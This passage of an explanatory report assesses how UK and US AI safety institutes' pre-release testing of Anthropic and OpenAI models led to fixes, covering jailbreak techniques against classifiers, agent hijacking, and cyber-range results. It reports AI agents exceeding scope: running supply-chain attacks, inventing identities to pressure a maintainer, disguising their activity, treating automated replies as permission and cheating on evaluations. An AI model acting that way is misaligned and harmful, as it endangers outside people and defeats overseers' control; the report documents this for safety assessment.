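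The US institute tested biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without software tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading data from tables. With a programming environment and standard bioinformatics packages, it slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's results, mainly on the sequence questions. None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but withheld the findings.

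The safeguard results were the worst from a developer's point of view. The US institute attacked Sonnet with public jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI used some public jailbreaks and some of its own, and found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that this matched earlier research on other AI systems. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* was more critical, finding "significant shortcomings" in the results for biology and safeguards.

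The testers gave the usual warning that a test does not certify a model as safe, and they acknowledged that they could conclude little from their results. UK AISI stated that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities. Most of its cyber tasks were at the two easiest levels, only two required expert skill, and none matched what a state's hackers can do. The tests could therefore show whether a model might help a novice or a junior professional, but they provided almost no evidence about whether it might help a skilled attacker. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so someone with a larger budget might get more out of the same model.

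### What changed as a result

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each release, but their published accounts describe no change to either model or its release. NIST reported no fixes, delays or added safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the joint test among the company's work with outside experts, next to an assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

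The developers may have made changes privately. TIME reported in January 2025 that UK AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. In a later answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government claimed that the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". That claim covers all of the more than 30 models UK AISI had tested by then, so it doesn't establish whether the findings led to changes in Sonnet or o1. The first fixes publicly documented in detail date from 2025.

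Anthropic had some reason not to hold Sonnet back over the jailbreaks. UK AISI had found in April 2024 that even basic jailbreaks worked on models already on the market, so Sonnet shared a weakness common to the industry. Sonnet also scored close to its rivals on most tests, which limits how much an attacker would gain by defeating its safeguards. If Anthropic did strengthen those safeguards later, it would probably have done so without the institutes' tests, because anyone with an account could have shown it the same public attacks.

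### What the tests were worth

If f, the share of harm that a change removes, is zero, as it looks in hindsight, the formula gives no credit for fixes in either case. But nobody knew beforehand that the tests would find so little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there was a 5% chance that the tests would find something serious enough to make the developer remove 40% of the harm. Then f is 2%, and with R at 100 units and q at 60%, signing was worth 0.8 units before costs. The jailbreak result is a reason to lower the figure, because it was the only clear weakness the testers reported and no recorded change followed.

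Officials learned that neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor o1 was much more capable than models already on sale, though they could have learned most of this after launch by using a paid account.

The tests did improve the institutes' methods. The US team rebuilt its 40 cyber puzzles to run on Inspect, testing software that UK AISI had publicly released in April 2024, and fixed errors in some of them. The biology results showed that testing a model without tools can understate its ability, which matters because real users have tools. The institutes could have done much of this work on public models. They needed unreleased ones only to learn how to test a faulty early version against a deadline, as they had to with o1.

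Working relations improved too. In June 2024 the US institute was reading British results, and by December it was running its own tests with help from intelligence and health agencies. But the institutes' access still depended on the companies' goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, and he said such relationships are hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Institutes that need to be invited back have a reason not to press a company that has ignored one of their findings.

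The tests also produced a public format for reporting results, written by the testers rather than the developer, with reference models, error bars and a list of limits. But the results came out four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, too late to inform decisions about whether to use either model at release. The format also had no place for the developer's response to the findings, although MPs had asked for that information in May.

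## Flaws found and fixed at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of flaws that the two government institutes had found in its products and what it had changed in response. There is no such record for the 2024 tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and acts on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the filters around its Claude models.

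The companies chose which flaws to describe, and both wanted to show that working with government is worthwhile. But NIST wrote that the posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and UK AISI linked to both accounts from its website. OpenAI also admitted to launching a product that an attacker could have hijacked, and a company is unlikely to invent such a flaw.

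### The safeguards under attack

The safeguards mattered more than in 2024 because the models had become more capable. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as its first release with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model might give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence of this and was acting as a precaution.

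OpenAI protected the product in layers. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which reasoned about each answer and decided whether the user could see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for suspicious accounts to ban. In OpenAI's own tests, the filter caught 96% of biology content, and the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

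Anthropic uses a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers to detect and block attempts to get around its models' refusals. UK AISI and CAISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

At both companies the testers mostly looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI expected that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need to question a model for weeks or months. A method that worked every time would help that person much more than a single dangerous answer.

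### What the testers could see

Both companies went well beyond the chat interface that British officials had settled for in 2023:

| Access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes of its safeguard systems | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Versions with some protections removed | A range from no protection to full protection |
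| Rules on harmful content | Internal policy on biological misuse | Detailed policy, including banned requests and scoring criteria |
| A view inside the filters | The monitoring models' written reasoning | The classifiers' scores |
| Other help | Some protections and all account bans switched off | Design details and a record of known flaws |

Anthropic's testers could see from the classifier scores how close each attempt had come to succeeding, and refine the more promising ones. At OpenAI, UK AISI could read a monitor's reasons for judging a message dangerous.

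Testers could compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of the reduced-safeguard models. A model tricked into answering may give a vague or wrong answer, so testers need to know what it would have said without any safeguards to tell whether the attack worked.

OpenAI's account bans would have stopped the testing early. To check its enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of its hired red-teamers' traffic through the normal process, which flagged every active tester, and staff then banned the accounts. UK AISI's work on the system from May to August would have been very difficult under the same enforcement.

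This kind of access makes a test less like a real attack. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI found some failures that criminals would have much more trouble reaching without the same information and skill. Fixing these failures still helps, but it reduces expected harm less than fixing a flaw that anyone could find.

Providing this access also took a lot of work. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers and met them about once a week, while Anthropic was in daily contact with them during critical phases. Both companies concluded that ongoing work with testers finds more than a single pre-launch test. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* attributes part of the results to non-public tools and safeguard details.

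### Fixes before release

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent. It started with o3, an existing OpenAI model, protected by an early version of the new safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

OpenAI reported in the system card, dated 17 July, that it had patched all seven attacks, so the fixes came before the launch. It also said it would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, which means it declared the attacks fixed before the institute had finished checking.

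A LessWrong commentary, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, argued that the most important question was how hard it would be to find the next flaw, and that this was still open after red-teamers had found flaws and OpenAI had fixed them.

According to OpenAI's September post, UK AISI kept testing until the release of GPT-5 in August and sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by then. Near the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. Outside a test, those warnings would probably have led to a ban.

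In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed parts of the product's engineering, corrected its policy enforcement, and trained some classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated tools, to measure and improve its monitoring.

OpenAI found it especially useful that UK AISI tested the whole product as well as its separate parts. The testers discovered that harmful material could enter or leave through routes that did not trigger moderation, so better filters would not have helped. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close these gaps.

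OpenAI did not say which of the later fixes it made before each launch. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, so an improvement made in late July could have been in place when GPT-5 launched but not when ChatGPT Agent did.

### Fixes after release

CAISI made its best-known finding after the public release of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given CAISI's team early access, which they used to learn how the system worked, but they attacked the released version.

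They found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, these could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

The CAISI team first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

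CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says OpenAI's engineers initially believed the flaws were harmless, while OpenAI's post says CAISI did. The difference matters for credit. In CyberScoop's account, OpenAI already knew about the flaws and had misjudged them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it knew about them before CAISI's report.

OpenAI did not date that report, but the work took place in July and the system card came out on 17 July, so users were probably exposed for days or weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

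Anthropic said the institutes had found flaws "both before and after deployment", but not which flaws were found when. Early versions of the classifiers could let a request through if it contained false statements, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also got past the filters by disguising harmful requests or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, which led to better detection.

The biggest change followed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. Such a redesign is likely to prevent more harm than a patch, and for longer, because it also covers related attacks that nobody has tried yet.

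At least one problem was still unresolved when Anthropic published its post. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards.

### What the companies' other testers missed

How much credit the agreement deserves for a fix depends on q, the chance that the company would have made the fix anyway. Both companies had other people looking for flaws, and the flaws those people missed are the best available evidence about q.

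Before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's staff and several cybersecurity organisations tested it for prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that CAISI used in its attack. The flaws still reached the public. CAISI's specialists were slow to see that the flaws were dangerous, so another team might have found them and given them a low priority. But CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search, and any security researcher with an account could have done the same. The chance that somebody else would have prompted the fix within a year seems to be about 40%.

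The evidence on UK AISI's seven universal attacks is harder to interpret. OpenAI also hired 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 crossed OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either patched each of these or decided that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours on the product and found three flaws that each got past some of the safeguard layers but not all.

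UK AISI started on an earlier, weaker version of the protections and could read the monitors' reasoning, which may help explain why the paid testers appear to have missed what it found. Some of UK AISI's findings may also have led to patches before the paid testers began, leaving them fewer flaws to find. A q of about 50% reflects this.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used several groups, whose results appear in the model's system card:

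- Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and its monitor would have blocked all three.
- Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed a sample of 60. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors.
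- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the system and found a possible way past the monitoring, but with much worse answers from the model.

FAR.AI described its result more strongly in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reporting that it got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI dealt with the problem before release. The two accounts are compatible if the attack got past every filter but produced poor answers.

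Either way, a paid tester found in 80 hours a serious weakness that remained after months of work with UK AISI. This raises q for the later monitoring fixes, because OpenAI evidently had another way to find such problems. However, FAR.AI received some of its funding from the British government through UK AISI.

There is less evidence about Anthropic, which did not say what its own staff had missed. Anthropic says its public bug bounties produce many varied reports, and disguised requests are a common kind of attack, so somebody would probably have reported them. It also said that specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws, and the jailbreak that led to the redesign sounds like one. FAR.AI also found serious vulnerabilities in Opus 4's safeguards but did not say whether they were related.

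These estimates of q are judgements, and any of them could be wrong by 20 percentage points or more:

| Fix | When | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | After release | 40% |
| UK AISI's seven universal attacks | Before ChatGPT Agent's release | 50% |
| UK AISI's later reports on monitoring and configuration | By GPT-5's release, some possibly after ChatGPT Agent's | 60% |
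| Disguised requests at Anthropic | Not specified | 75% |
| Anthropic's redesign | Not specified | 45% |

A fix with a higher q can be more valuable if it reduces a larger harm. The flaws CAISI found threatened individual users' accounts, while UK AISI was working on protections against biological weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm is 5 units from account hijacking and 100 units from biological misuse. If CAISI's fix removes 20% of the harm from hijacking, it counts for 0.6 units at a q of 40%. If UK AISI's later reports remove 5% of the harm from biological misuse, they count for 2 units at a q of 60%, more than three times as much.

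Little of the work in these accounts depended on secret knowledge of weapons. Much of UK AISI's advantage came from time, skilled attackers and detailed access to the safeguards. OpenAI could have given a contractor the same access, which is a reason to set q higher. But a company may be more willing to show its full defences to a government body than to a private firm that also works for its rivals. The accounts don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would otherwise have bought the same depth of testing. If they would have, the estimates would rise by perhaps 10 to 20 points.

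### The 40-fold increase in attack time

Three months later, UK AISI published broader evidence that safeguards were improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on work with more than 30 systems since November 2023. An expert needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one of these systems, and more than seven hours on another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold difference.

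The expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack, which got answers to 98% of the harmful requests. The later system required a new and complex attack, which got answers to 89%. Part of the 40-fold gap therefore comes from having to invent a method instead of applying a known one. That is still progress, since most people who want to misuse a model can only copy published attacks. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

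However, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his UK AISI team's work, Davies called the time taken to attack a model a "pretty rough metric". He also said his team's methods improved whenever the defences did, and that the problem was far from solved.

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the result more generously. It described a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which sounds like steady progress across the industry. The institute's report compares two unnamed systems and does not say that they came from the same developer.

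Progress was uneven in the report's other comparisons. The team took about 30 minutes to break one recent model's safeguards against biological misuse and about five hours to break those of another company's model. Within a single model, biological requests took five hours, but another kind of harmful request took only 10 minutes. A model can therefore have strong protection against weapons requests and weak protection against others, which may help explain why, as SC Media reported, at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 soon after its release, despite about 5,000 hours of red-teaming.

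UK AISI's testing could have caused some of the 40-fold gain, but the available evidence suggests the companies were mainly responsible. Davies attributed the gain to their targeted investment in extra classifiers and training. His explanation is more credible because his team had helped both Anthropic and OpenAI fix flaws, which gave him a reason to claim more for the institute.

The Trends Report also found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public attack competition. This rules out the competing explanation that smarter models are simply better at recognising an attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort and money that went into developing, testing and deploying them.

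The report says that progress followed new training methods (such as one OpenAI published in 2024), real-time monitoring (such as Anthropic's classifiers), and a greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's testing belongs to the last of these, so the conclusion doesn't exclude a contribution from the institute. The companies built the training methods and the monitoring, without which the testers would have had much less to improve.

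Comparing kinds of request doesn't separate the two explanations either. The companies spent most on protection against biological misuse, and UK AISI concentrated its work with OpenAI on the same area, so biological safeguards would improve fastest under either explanation. A better test would compare two companies that spent similar amounts, only one of which had worked with the institute, but nobody has published those figures.

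OpenAI reported that its safeguards became stronger during the collaboration, but it would have made some of that progress by August anyway. The 33/50 Program's baseline has the same weakness.

Even a useful contribution from the institute could be a small part of the 40-fold increase. If the second model would have taken five hours to break without government testing, and the institute's findings raised this to seven, the company's own work would account for a 30-fold increase and the institute's for a further 1.4-fold increase. The two extra hours might still matter, because monitoring is more likely to detect a longer attack.

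The benefit is also temporary, because some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the model and easily remove its refusals. UK AISI broke one such model in about 20 minutes. The Trends Report cites outside data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a safeguard on a closed model keeps a dangerous ability out of general reach for less than a year, during which governments and laboratories can prepare.

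## The 2026 cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A government can prepare for a dangerous AI ability only if it learns about that ability in time. In 2026 UK AISI used much of its access to measure how far the newest models could get in attacking a computer network. This work found few flaws for developers to fix, so the tests' value depends mostly on what officials and companies did after learning the results.

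### The 32-step attack on a company network

The puzzles that UK AISI used in 2024 test one hacking skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

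In April 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

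The range had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so an attacker who let it process more might get further.

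Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public. At the same time, it launched Project Glasswing, an alliance with rival laboratories and other companies to test cybersecurity (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that Anthropic had suggested the model was too dangerous for general release before UK AISI published its results. The institute later called its work pre-deployment testing, so Anthropic may have seen the findings before it decided. But UK AISI did not claim to have influenced the decision, and Anthropic had its own assessment of the model.

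Some of the official advice also came before the test. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber defence, had published joint guidance on using AI for defence on 30 March, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted. After publishing the test results, UK AISI urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and directed them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Safety Institute Finds Claude Mythos Can Execute Autonomous Enterprise Cyber Attacks* says the business secretary "reportedly" issued an emergency advisory to company leaders after the test.

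In May the institute tested a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

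The May result weakens the case for relying on a single test before release, because the model's measured ability changed within weeks while its name stayed the same. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones by then, which suggested that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

UK AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because only six of the institute's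 tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### Attacks that nobody requested

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. The institute gave the model a security task inside a simulation and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside the scope of the task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

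Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly spotted a problem. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% may overstate what would happen under supervision. However, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The institute's main reservation was that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

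OpenAI had already restricted Astra on the basis of its own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, the first of its models to receive that rating. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group at first and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI attributed these steps to its own tests and to lessons from July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The post does not mention UK AISI.

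OpenAI and UK AISI got nearly opposite results on Astra's behaviour. UK AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope software more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests included "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intend.

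Both results can be accurate because the tests covered different scenarios. OpenAI based its honeypots on the Hugging Face break-in and tested whether a model would attack the systems surrounding its task, while the model in UK AISI's test attacked outside software projects. Good behaviour in one scenario doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, which is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer design some of the tests.

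There is weak evidence that OpenAI responded to UK AISI's finding. On 9 September it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the honeypot test related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The trade site Forkast had reported the finding within days of the launch, so it could have prompted the revision. But OpenAI gave no reason in its change log, and may have been answering other critics.

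UK AISI published its own post on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. The institute said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block these attacks, and that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary. OpenAI had already introduced such monitoring, so the finding supported an existing safeguard.

### The Zero Energy range

Models released in the spring could already finish The Last Ones, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and protects its network with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The designers did not build in a route through these defences.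 To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research systems, without hints.

UK AISI published the results in December 2026. The counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
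|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

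Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in, so the test is weak evidence of how well they could get in from outside. Real companies usually have cloud services and many more users, which can help or hinder an attacker.

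The institute still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. Larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve on them. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The results came too late to affect either launch. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier with tighter limits on cyber use, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that UK AISI's finding supported OpenAI's existing "Critical" rating for both models.

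Zero Energy has a much clearer link to official advice, because Haigh relied directly on its result in a companion post. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't maintain. He also expected attackers to have open models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

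According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged that none of the recommendations was new but said the urgency was new. The test therefore gave the NCSC a better argument for measures it already recommended.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

UK AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk in July 2026. To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, the institute ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that agents (models working on their own over many steps) could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

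Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, though most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

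The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It admitted that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being alert.

The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several that they weren't but, as OpenAI pointed out in its own account, did not explain what they were allowed to do with open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the information to solve the task properly.

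UK AISI had reason to expect trouble, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gave a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained that cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. The institute later wrote that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

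Its security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then up to three days had passed since the first action, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents.

The institute told GitHub, the platform where the agent had proposed its code, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It planned an independent review by METR and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also announced changes to how it tests:

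- Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and they are building finer controls on which parts of the network it can reach.
- New monitoring will flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
- Extra checks should make sure that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

AISI described the security changes already made and the work that remains in a blog post of 1 October, and examined why Mythos 5 attempted the attack in another of 23 October. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, and the institute separately monitored what the models did. The September test of Astra also covered much the same behaviour as the July attack, including fake identities, but in a simulation. UK AISI said that information from earlier incidents had been valuable for assessing models.

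OpenAI and Anthropic had similar breaches in their own evaluations that summer, so these failures were not unique to government testing. But the British runs added to the risk for people who had never agreed to take part. A fair assessment of the programme has to hold it responsible for the harm the agents might have done, even though a careful maintainer prevented it.

### Credit for knowledge that changes no model

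The developers of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra chose the restrictions on their models' release themselves. If tests deserve credit only when they lead to a documented change to a model, these deserve very little. One reason to give them some credit anyway is that officials would have planned badly without them. A government that relied on the November 2025 estimate would have expected models' cyber ability to grow half as fast as the February estimate indicated, and even UK AISI, which had early access, was wrong about Zero Energy.

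The developer also has no control over what officials do with a finding. If ministers ignore a warning, it seems unfair to mark down the company that made the warning possible. OpenAI also let UK AISI test Astra without its cyber classifiers, which someone with an ordinary account cannot do.

However, much of this knowledge was available elsewhere. Three months before the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had announced that Astra could attack well-protected systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reported that the success rate on the easiest group of challenges against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. Government testing added an independent check and a very clear example, but the general conclusion would have been public without it.

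Political statements made around the time of these events were not necessarily responses to them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July, before the July incident, that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, though eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) connected the debate to the incident. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the state of AI a "tipping point" the day before UK AISI published the Zero Energy results. Officials may have briefed him, but nothing in the reports connects his remark to the results.

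Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026) describes a more practical measure, in which teams spent a month using the newest models to search for weaknesses in the code of nine government organisations. Work like this can prevent attacks. The British tests would deserve a good deal of credit if they had prompted it, but Intertek does not give them as the reason.

Rewarding knowledge for its own sake would also reward publicity, because a frightening test result advertises a product's power. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely, given how embarrassing the incidents were.

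It is better to credit the chance that someone acts, estimated before knowing whether they did. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-run attacks would cause British organisations 100 units of expected harm over the next year. In response to the NCSC's warning, strengthened by the Zero Energy result, organisations that bear 2% of that harm halve theirs, which prevents 1 unit. If there is a 70% chance that they would have acted just as quickly on other warnings, the test gets credit for 0.3 units. OpenAI, UK AISI and the NCSC were all necessary, so an equal split gives each 0.1.

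The July incident can cancel most of this benefit. If the malicious code had a 2% chance of getting through and would have done 10 units of damage, the testing programme caused 0.2 units of expected harm, two-thirds of the 0.3 units the warning was worth. If more organisations responded, so that those responding bore 10% of the harm instead of 2%, the warning would be worth 1.5 units and the same incident would cancel a much smaller share of it.

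This credit should also expire, because a warning is useful only until attackers get the ability it describes. In July, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, attackers could get a model similar to April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, although UK AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability so soon. Once attackers have such a model, the value of the April test depends on how many organisations strengthened their defences over the summer, which is much harder to measure than a model's score on a cyber range.

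## The Hugging Face breach and the risks that arise before release

Pre-deployment testing comes near the end of a model's development, after the developer has trained the model, run its own evaluations and often used the model internally. Some models are never released to the public. In July 2026, one such model, a research prototype at OpenAI, carried out most of an attack on another company.

### How an internal test reached Hugging Face

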